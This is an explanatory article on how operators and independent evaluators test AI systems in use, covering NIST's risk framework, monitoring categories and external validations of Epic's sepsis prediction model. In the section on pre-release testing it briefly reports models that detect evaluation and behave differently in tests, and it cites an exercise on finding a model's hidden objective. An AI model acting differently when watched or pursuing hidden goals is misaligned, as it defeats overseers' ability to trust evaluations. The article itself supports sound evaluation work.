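# Operators and evaluators as independent testers of AI systems in use

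## Who operators and evaluators are, and what they test

Operators and evaluators are the people and organisations that examine an AI system once it is in use. An operator runs the system and acts on its output, as a hospital does with software that warns of sepsis, or a police force with cameras that recognise faces. (EU law uses "operator" more broadly to include suppliers, and calls the party that runs a system the "deployer".) An evaluator examines how well a system performs, and may work inside or outside the organisation that built or runs it. Evaluators include auditors, university researchers and commercial testing firms. The developer, which builds or supplies the system, has usually tested it before the sale. Operators and evaluators can check whether the system does what the developer promised for its actual users and in its actual setting, which the developer could not do.

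The initial draft of the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI, puts operators and evaluators in a single group. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the draft for comment in March 2022, and one commenter, the consulting firm Avanade, objected to the grouping. The disagreement is about whether an organisation that uses a system can also judge it fairly.

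### One group or two

NIST sorted everyone with a part in managing AI risk into four groups. "AI system stakeholders" commission, fund, buy, build or deploy a system, and have the most control over it. "External stakeholders", such as standards bodies and advocacy groups, supply norms and guidance, and the general public experiences the effects. The fourth group, operators and evaluators, provides "monitoring and formal/informal test, evaluation, validation, and verification" of performance, against both technical and socio-technical requirements. (NIST shortens test, evaluation, verification and validation to TEVV.) This group included organisations that run AI systems, users who act on the output where a mistake could do serious harm, expert end users, professional auditors, and researchers in universities, government and companies. A hospital would belong to two groups, with its purchasing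 department among the AI system stakeholders and its doctors among the operators.

Operators and evaluators can reasonably be grouped together because they all see the system at work. NIST explains why that matters in the outline of its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). A developer knows the model in depth but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will use it, while the end user knows the requirements and the context but lacks the developer's technical insight.

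In its notes on NIST's draft, Avanade objected that the grouping seems to place nearly all the risk in building and installing a system, and almost none in using it. Avanade granted that this may often be true, but with surveillance technology, facial recognition or software that writes text, the risk sometimes lies in using the system, which puts an operator in a very different position from an auditor. Avanade added that the grouping conflicts with the "three lines of defence", a common model of risk management in large firms. In that model, the people who run a process are the first line and answer for its risks. Risk and compliance specialists are the second line and oversee the first, and internal auditors are the third and check the other two. An operator belongs to the first line and an auditor to the third, so putting both in one category blurs the separation the model is meant to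 keep.

Avanade has the stronger argument about interests. A police force decides whom to put on a watchlist and how close a match must be before an officer stops someone, and the same software will make more or fewer mistakes depending on those choices. When the force then measures the error rate, it is partly evaluating its own decisions. But NIST's grouping was reasonable with regard to knowledge, because without the operator, there may be no one who knows what the system is actually used for.

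Version 1.0 of the framework, which NIST published in 2023, has no combined group for operators and evaluators. Its list of roles, NIST's *Appendix A*, is organized by task instead of by people. "Operation and monitoring" means running the system and regularly assessing its output and impacts. Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) tasks, which start as early as the design stage, mean examining the system or its parts, or finding and fixing problems. Those who verify and validate should "ideally" be distinct from those who test and evaluate. A companion chapter, NIST's *Audience* (2023), recommends as best practice that the people who build and use a model be separate from those who verify and validate it.

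This gives Avanade part of what it asked for. Someone who uses a model should no longer be the one to validate it. But the framework is voluntary, and its appendix still lists evaluators and auditors under operation and monitoring, alongside system operators and product developers. Version 1.0 also has a separate entry for affected individuals and communities, who may never use the system themselves. Avanade had asked for something similar, giving the example of pedestrians in the path of a driverless vehicle.

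The list of roles may change again. According to the notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the framework is being revised, and the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework's appendix includes diversity, equity and inclusion specialists among the people it lists for design work.

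Bank supervision separates these jobs more clearly. In November 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence", citing an executive order of October 2026. The framework has separate components for performance monitoring, testing, and internal audit with independent challenge. The OCC places monitoring under oversight and the other two under assurance, which covers evidence that controls still work. It also suggests more independent validation where a failure would have more serious consequences.

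### Verification, validation and the other terms

In an invented example, a parcel company buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions about deliveries and refunds. The contract with the developer requires the chatbot to answer at least 95% of refund questions correctly.

Evaluation is the general term for judging how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification is evaluation against a system's stated requirements, so the parcel company verifies the chatbot when it checks the 95% figure. Validation is evaluation of whether the system serves its intended purpose in its actual setting, such as whether customers with a lost parcel get their money back without having to telephone. The chatbot could pass verification and fail validation if it states the refund rule correctly but most customers want to know where their parcel is. As NIST observed in its 2025 outline, validation, unlike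 verification, requires knowledge of the use case and of the organisation's own needs. A developer can therefore verify a product alone but needs the operator's help to validate it.

Testing, one of several methods of evaluation, can be formal or informal. In a formal test, the tester fixes the measure, the sample and the pass criterion before seeing any results. The parcel company might draw 500 real refund questions at random, have two experienced employees agree on the right answer to each, and set the pass mark at 95%. An informal test has no fixed protocol. Staff might spend an afternoon trying to confuse the chatbot, or a manager might read the week's complaints. Formal tests produce a number that someone else can reproduce, but informal tests are better at finding kinds of failure that nobody thought to include in the sample.

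Suppose the chatbot gets 475 of the 500 questions right, which is exactly 95%. For a proportion p in a random sample of size n, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.9 percentage points here. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 93% to 97%, so the company can't yet be sure that the developer has kept the contract.

The answers on which the two employees agreed are the ground truth, the correct answers against which the company scores the output. Ground truth is easy to establish for a refund rule, which is written down, but much harder for customer satisfaction, because customers who give up leave little evidence.

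Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of a system in use. In the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define it broadly, to include tracking, evaluation and any other gathering of information once a system is at least partly in operation. One purpose of monitoring is to catch drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, use or performance. If the parcel company starts shipping abroad, customers will ask about customs duties, and a test from the previous spring no longer represents the questions the chatbot gets.

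None of this vocabulary is quite settled. In August 2026 NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft method for building customised assessments. The first item it asked for comment on was the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

### From a vague demand to a testable requirement

The 2022 draft lists four technical characteristics: accuracy, reliability, robustness, and resilience or security. NIST described them as factors that designers and developers directly control and that evaluators can measure by standard criteria. Reliability means the system gives consistent results, within statistical error. Robustness means it copes with uncontrolled variations, such as a customer's spelling mistakes. Resilience means it also withstands attacks and unexpected uses, such as a customer trying to talk the chatbot into a refund that the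 rules forbid.

In the draft, NIST defined accuracy by how well a model captures a relationship in its training data, which is of limited use to an operator whose own data look different. The standard measures still apply. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages to the chatbot need a human, and that the chatbot hands over 90 messages, including 60 of those 100. Its recall, the share of the messages needing a human that it caught, is 60%. Its precision, the share of its handovers that were warranted, is 67%. If the company lowers the threshold, the score above which the chatbot hands a message over, recall will rise, but the staff will usually also get more messages that did not need them. No statistic can determine whether missed messages or unnecessary handovers are worse, so NIST called the choice of an acceptable accuracy threshold "highly context-dependent".

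The socio-technical characteristics in the draft are explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias. Explainability concerns how the system arrives at an output, and interpretability concerns what that output means to the person who has to act on it. According to NIST, these characteristics need significant human input, and no automated process can yet measure them. People have to choose the metric and the threshold. The draft lists fairness, accountability and transparency separately as "guiding principles". These are social values that an organisation must turn into policy before anyone can derive low-level requirements from them.

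Avanade's notes give an example of turning a worry into a requirement. The worry is that a customer service chatbot will anger people. The indicator is the number of customers a day who ask for a human instead. The threshold might be 20, at which point the manager might launch a review. Avanade argued that NIST had conflated the indicator, which is what one measures, with the threshold, which is the value at which somebody must act. A usable requirement also needs a population, which specifies whose experience counts. The table applies this to the parcel company. The first row adapts Avanade's figures, and those in the other rows are invented.

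| Demand | Measure | Population | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It should not anger customers" | Requests for a human | All customers in one day | 20 | The manager reviews the conversations |
| "It should be fair" | Gap in correct refund answers | Customers writing in English and in Spanish | 3 percentage points | Staff answer the worse-served group until the developer fixes the fault |
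| "It should be usable" | Customers who contact the company again about the same parcel within a week | Everyone who asked about a missing parcel | 15% | The company interviews some of them and changes the wording |

Writing the requirements out this way shows their weaknesses. Twenty requests a day would be alarming if 100 people used the chatbot but trivial if 50,000 did, so a rate would be more useful than a count. For the fairness row, with accuracy near 95%, the company must score about 400 answers in each language before the margin of error on the gap shrinks to the three points it cares about. That would take over a year for a company with 30 Spanish-speaking customers a month. The first row is also easy to game, since the company could reduce requests for a human by hiding the button. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report raised this problem as Goodhart's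 law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people make it a target.

Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) describe a more systematic way to write requirements in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*. They gave specialists in financial services a worksheet with six entries: the use case, the sector, the direct and indirect users, the intended outcomes, the expected good and bad impacts, and the metrics. They then used a language model to expand the resulting use cases, such as support for an internal call centre, into 107 detailed test scenarios. People reviewed the titles, then the core elements, then the full narratives. The entry for indirect users is the most valuable because it makes the specialists name people who never interact with the system and whom a purchasing contract would probably leave out. This work only prepares for tests, and it is not yet known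 whether scenarios written this way predict performance in use better than ordinary ones.

Some demands are hard to test against a threshold. NIST conceded in the 2025 outline that testing may never fully settle heavily debated matters such as ethical behaviour. An evaluator can leave a concept like satisfaction broad and survey users about it, which loses some precision, or break it into narrow metrics, which loses part of what people meant by it. In other cases, no threshold helps. NIST noted in 2022 that a system may satisfy every fairness measure and still do harm by existing, which raises the question of whether anyone should deploy it at all.

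### What tests before release leave open

Developers now commonly test their systems before release. Rao and colleagues consider those tests valuable, but most take place in controlled environments. Many AI systems give different outputs for the same input, so a single good result guarantees less than it would with ordinary software. Real users also interact with a system in far more ways than a test designer can list. Researchers have found models that detect when someone is evaluating them, and these models may behave differently in tests than in use.

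NIST describes evaluation results as time-bound, because the environment around a system changes and some systems keep learning. Even a perfect test of the system alone would also miss what people do with it. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish first-order effects, the immediate outputs of a system, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of its use. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, can show how often a system finds the most accurate answer, but finding out whether an AI assistant improves the quality of people's work requires studying them at work. The parcel company's staff might stop checking refunds because the chatbot is usually right, and the chatbot's score would not show this. *Reality Check* is a position paper, so it argues for studying use but does not measure how much benchmarks miss.

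People discuss the gap between laboratory and real-world performance more confidently than the direct evidence on its size warrants. Choong and colleagues write that real-world performance often falls short of laboratory results. They suspect that unrealistic test scenarios are part of the reason, because developers may train and test on small or sanitised data when the real data are too sensitive to share. They also acknowledge that the most compelling examples tend to come up at practitioners' workshops, not in published research. Older experience with conventional software is similar. According to NASA's handbook, checkers found faults in software for the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, despite the work of the agency's best engineers. NASA uses this to argue for its own independent checking programme, so it has an interest in the claim, but faults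 found this late in such carefully built software still matter as evidence.

Testing in use does not replace testing before release. If an operator waits for live data to reveal a dangerous fault, its customers will encounter the fault first. It is also harder to judge a system's outputs in use, because the correct answers are often late, expensive to obtain or missing, whereas a test has answers prepared in advance.

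### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues divide the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories. They drew the categories from 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The right-hand column applies each category to the parcel company.

| Category | Question | What the parcel company might measure |
|---|---|---|
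| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Correct refund answers in a fresh sample each month |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Response times and failed connections |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether customers understand the answers and know they are talking to a machine |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract other customers' addresses |
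| Compliance | Does it adhere to the relevant rules? | Answers that contradict consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether customers who struggle with text stop claiming refunds they are due |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. None of the categories is called fairness, so an operator would notice that the chatbot serves Spanish speakers worse only if the operator split its functionality figures by language. The last category is also much vaguer than the first, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of metrics for benefits to people among its gaps.

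Functionality is harder to test than it looks, because testing it requires information that many operators don't have. Workshop participants mentioned missing ground truth, the lack of a baseline from when the system was new, and uncertainty over how large a deviation should trigger a review. A parcel company that never recorded its chatbot's accuracy in the first month can't tell in the twelfth whether performance has declined.

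Human factors made up a larger share of workshop participants' remarks than of the literature excerpts, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that the wide range of human factors problems participants raised may mean researchers have neglected the subject. That seems plausible, though counts of remarks and papers measure what people discuss and are weak evidence of how much monitoring anyone does.

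### Independent of whom

Engineers worked out what independence means for software long before today's AI systems. The US National Academies describe it as a checking team's freedom to work without interference or restraint, and NASA divides it into technical, managerial and cost independence. JDN's *Definition of IV&V*, a Malaysian government page, similarly describes the checking organisation as "technically, managerially, and financially independent of the development organization". For the parcel company, this would mean examining the chatbot with its own people and tools, deciding for itself what to examine, and paying for the work from a budget that the developer doesn't control.

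An operator can be fully independent of the developer. The parcel company has no stake in the developer's reputation and has good reason to find out whether it paid for a bad product. It loses some of this independence if it can see the chatbot's performance only through a dashboard that the developer supplies, since the developer then decides what counts as an error.

Independence from the operator is a separate matter, and the operator's own staff fall short of it, however honest they are. Someone at the parcel company chose this chatbot, perhaps cut call-centre jobs because of it, and decided how hard it should be to reach a human. An internal auditor is further removed from those decisions than the manager who made them, but has the same employer. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are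 so many compliance failures.

A tester's independence also depends on who pays. If the parcel company hires a testing firm, the firm is independent of the developer and outside the company's chain of command, but it may want to be hired again, and the contract may let the company keep a bad report private. If the developer pays, the same pressures favour the developer. A university group with a public grant avoids both pressures but often can't get the data, so the tester with the fewest ties to either company may be the least able to find a fault. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to detect a model's hidden objective. Access to some of the training data accounted for most of the difference in results, and the one team that had none of it did not find the objective.

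How much independence a test needs depends on what is in dispute. If the parcel company wants to know whether the chatbot meets the 95% in the contract, its own staff are good judges, because the company gains nothing by flattering the developer. If customers suspect that the company is trying to save money by making it hard to reach a human, the same staff are poor judges, even with the same sample and skill.

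## Hospitals test a sepsis alert they bought

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment improves the chances of survival, but the first signs are vague and doctors have no definitive test. Many hospitals therefore run software that estimates each patient's risk from the electronic record and alerts staff when the risk is high.

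The best-known of these products is the Epic Sepsis Model. Its developer, Epic Systems, sells the electronic health records that more than half of US hospitals use. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression, a fairly simple formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. Epic built it from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert.

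Most people who have tested the model work for hospitals that use it, so they are independent of Epic but not of the hospitals that bought the product.

### Michigan's test of version 1

In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 (6.6%) involved sepsis.

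Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Singh's team got 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes the team's result.

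The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients across all possible thresholds. Staff see the alerts that a single threshold produces, which was 6 at Michigan. The table scales the published rates to 1,000 hospitalisations.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The model caught 22 of the 66 sepsis cases, a sensitivity (the medical name for recall) of 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who got no alert, was 83% (775 of 934). It raised alerts for 181 patients, 18% of the total, and only 22 of those alerts, or 12%, were right. Doctors call this figure, the precision, the positive predictive value. The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who had no sepsis, was 95%. Declaring every patient free of sepsis would have been right almost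 as often, since 93% of all patients had none.

Singh's team also found that the model was poorly calibrated, meaning its predicted risks did not match the observed risks. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, about 20 of them will develop the condition. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a model doubled every patient's true risk, its AUROC would not change, but a doctor who took the numbers literally would overtreat.

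### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's objection that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration and skipped the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. Epic argued that the researchers' threshold was low, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. It also rejected the charge of secrecy, telling Fierce Healthcare that the full formula is available to administrators at customer hospitals (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*).

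The objection about the threshold is weak. Michigan's operations committee had chosen 6 for the hospital's live alerts, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of the cases and would have missed more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. "Hypothetical" was fair in one respect, since Singh's team left out hospitalisations in which alerts could have reached staff. They measured what the model would have flagged and did not observe anyone responding to an alert.

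Epic's better argument was that the model could still have helped. It counted 183 patients whom the alerts would probably have identified and staff might otherwise have missed. Singh's team wrote that the model identified only 7% of patients with sepsis whom a clinician had missed. Since 183 is 7% of 2,552, the two sides seem to have been describing the same patients. Finding them would have required alerts on about 6,900 hospitalisations, or 38 for each patient found. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on how much work they cause and how much earlier treatment would have helped, but the study didn't measure either.

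Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that hospitals and departments bill differently, and that clinicians miss sepsis. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which is of little use to a doctor who wants to recognise it sooner. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over definition and timing.

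An earlier test suggests that the definition of sepsis accounts for some of the gap. In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), Bennett, Russell and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, identified sepsis from billing codes, as Epic did. They got 0.73 at five Colorado hospitals, much nearer to Epic's range, although the patients also differed.

Other hospitals also had low figures. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies covering 11 hospital sites and got an AUROC of 0.65, and all 11 sites scored below Epic's range. Nine of the sites came from one study of more than 800,000 encounters, in which the figures ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several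 conditions. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

### How treatment contaminates the test

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics through the electronic record. Version 1 uses antibiotics as an input, so the patient's score rises and triggers an alert at 12:15. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 1:00. A tester who compares only those last two times will count the alert as a correct prediction made 45 minutes in advance, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis.

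Kamran and colleagues measured how much of version 1's accuracy arose this way. Using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, they calculated the same measures three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
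| Only those before the criteria and before any order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the last row is no better than chance, yet it matters most to a doctor, because in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had ordered fluids, antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects some of the model's data unintentionally encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

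Part of the drop would be expected of any model, because the record contains less information early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. Bennett and colleagues had seen a sign of the problem in Colorado, where the score reached their threshold a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test.

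The ground truth has the same weakness as the inputs. Researchers mostly use a consensus definition called Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection together with worsening organ function. Testers cannot look up suspicion directly, so they infer it from an order for a culture combined with antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated therefore does not count as a case, and an alert gets no credit for identifying that patient. In *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023), a model given only the "suspected infection" entry could reproduce 98% of the variation in the Sepsis-3 label.

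The official time of onset may also be too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Clinicians answering a survey may be quicker to suspect sepsis than they would be on a busy ward, so seven hours is probably an overestimate. Still, an alert that comes three hours before the official onset may come after a good doctor would have started treatment.

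### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a large set of small decision trees instead of a single formula, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had version 1. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems: Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory in Georgia and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had first trained it locally. To compare them fairly, the researchers found the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each system.

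| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

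Version 2 is clearly better. Version 1 was still running in the background on the same patients, and it managed only 0.65 to 0.84. The researchers also moved the finishing line forward to a clinician's first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Version 2 still scored between 0.80 and 0.90, so it does much more than pick up on doctors' suspicions. Its results broadly agree with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported from its own tests. (Wong and colleagues give a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for that range.)

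The thresholds matter more to a hospital than the AUROC does. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but is well below Emory's threshold of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. Developers can't give the right threshold in a manual, because it depends on each hospital's patients and on the data used for local training.

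The last row of the table covers patients the researchers left out. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. Patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour, before a blood count, therefore had no usable score. At Michigan they made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model flagged 60% of the other 70%, so it gave a usable warning in about 42% of all cases there. The same calculation gives 54% for Emory. A model can't reasonably be expected to predict sepsis in people who arrive with it, but a hospital that plans its staffing around "60% sensitivity" should know that the figure excludes these patients. Faster blood counts could raise the share of all cases that get a usable warning, even with the same software.

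### How often an alert is right

Michigan's positive predictive value follows from the sensitivity of 0.60, the specificity of 0.83, and the 4.1% sepsis rate among the encounters left after the exclusions.

PPV = (sensitivity × incidence) / (sensitivity × incidence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − incidence))

= (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 ≈ 0.13

Out of 10,000 patients, 410 have sepsis and the model flags 246 of them. It also flags 17% of the 9,590 who don't, which is 1,630 people. Most alerts are false because most patients don't have sepsis. On a ward where 20% of patients had sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right in 47% of its alerts.

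The 13% is the chance that a patient whom the model flags at some point will go on to develop sepsis before leaving the hospital. A nurse who gets an alert needs to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon, so Wong and colleagues also assessed each score separately over the following four hours. Only about 2% to 4% of the high scores were followed by sepsis within that time, and staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 of them to find one case. A typical Michigan patient received 93 scores, and someone who stays above the threshold all night adds dozens of false alarms to the count. Over 12 hours, staff would have had to check 21 to 35 scores per case, and over the whole stay, 4 to 8. The researchers suggest that the whole-stay figures can guide slower measures, such as putting a patient on a watchlist.

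Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an even wider gap at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not trained version 2 locally. The AUROC was 0.86 by patient but 0.62 by prediction. They argue that the usual method, evaluating by patient, makes the model look better than it is. For that analysis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Most patients without sepsis went home within hours, so there was little time for a false alarm. Wong and colleagues' AUROCs by prediction were higher, from 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours. Local training may explain some of the difference, and so may the method, since Tuttle and colleagues left out the first two hours and averaged the results hour by hour.

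Hospitals can reduce interruptions by muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one. Wong and colleagues simulated this and recommend it. They found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, though the share of false ones stayed high. However, Tuttle and colleagues found that muting lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, and the mute can then suppress the later, correct alert. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the system with muting on, since its staff will use it that way.

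### The fairness audit

Wong and colleagues also compared the model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance closely followed how common sepsis was in each group, and they saw no major deviation that suggested the model was unfair to any group.

That is reassuring about ranking, but their audit reported incidence, typical scores and AUROC for each group, which don't show error rates at the alert threshold. Tuttle and colleagues published error rates by group at Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25. Among patients without sepsis, 32% of those over 69 got a false alert, compared with fewer than 1% of those under 34. The model caught 67% of sepsis cases in the older group and 35% in the younger group, although the second figure rests on only 54 cases. Much of this difference is expected when one threshold applies to groups with very different risks. Still, a young patient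 with sepsis is less likely to be flagged, and a hospital might reasonably want to know that before choosing one threshold for everyone.

The problem with the ground truth also affects the audit. If doctors were slower to suspect sepsis in some group and never ordered cultures or antibiotics for some of its patients, those patients would not count as cases. The group would appear to have less sepsis than it did, and the audit could not show the missed cases.

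### A silent test at Mass General Brigham

Live alerts can change the data that testers use to judge them. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help qualify the patient as a Sepsis-3 case. The model's prediction then looks correct partly because a doctor acted on it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They think the effect was probably small, because version 1 had already been issuing alerts and the rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the switch to version 2. Running both versions without alerts would have been better, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

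Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, had no such alerts to turn off. Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on about 250,000 of its past encounters and ran it silently at nine hospitals from March to August 2024. The software calculated a score every 15 minutes and stored it where clinicians would not see it. This kind of test uses live data, with their gaps and delays, and leaves treatment unchanged.

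The researchers then scored the same predictions for the same 198,494 encounters against three official definitions of sepsis. The right-hand column shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how often alerts are right across all sensitivities.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event (CDC) | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
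| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 (Medicare) | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

Epic would have met a contractual requirement for an AUROC of at least 0.88 under two definitions of sepsis but not under the third. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, while Sepsis-3, on which the hospitals had trained the model, gives the highest precision. A requirement for a sepsis alert therefore has to name the definition as well as the number.

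Any report of an AUROC should also describe the patients. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted. Most of them clearly did not have sepsis, and ranking them low raises a model's AUROC. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. The same effect may have raised the AUROC of 0.92 at MetroHealth, where the median stay was about five hours.

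At a score of 9, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases with a median of 3.4 hours' warning. It flagged 21% of all encounters, and 11% of those alerts were correct. Dutta and colleagues judged the model's calibration relatively poor and warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Even at the highest thresholds, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

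Their paper is less clear on contamination. They conclude that the model did not do significantly worse when they counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. That holds for blood cultures and antibiotics under Sepsis-3. But when they kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell sharply, from 0.89 to 0.75, although the precision-recall area rose to 0.38. Version 2 seems much less dependent on doctors' suspicions than version 1 was, but the evidence does not show that it is independent of them.

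### Checking for drift

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues write in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and ways of recording data change.

Sometimes the change is sudden. When COVID-19 reached the United States, version 1's alerts jumped across 24 hospitals even though the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The number of patients had fallen by 35%, Healthcare IT News reported in *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*. The researchers did not check whether the additional alerts were right. Some may well have been, because many of these patients were gravely ill, but hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.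 A hospital could have detected the change within days by counting alerts per patient, which needs no ground truth.

Gradual drift is harder to detect. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve every week and found no drift. With about 240 Sepsis-3 cases a week, each weekly AUROC has a margin of error of nearly 0.03, by a standard approximation. A single week's figure could therefore show a large drop but not a small decline, which would appear only as a trend over many weeks. The test also ran from spring to the end of summer, so it provides little evidence about the influenza season.

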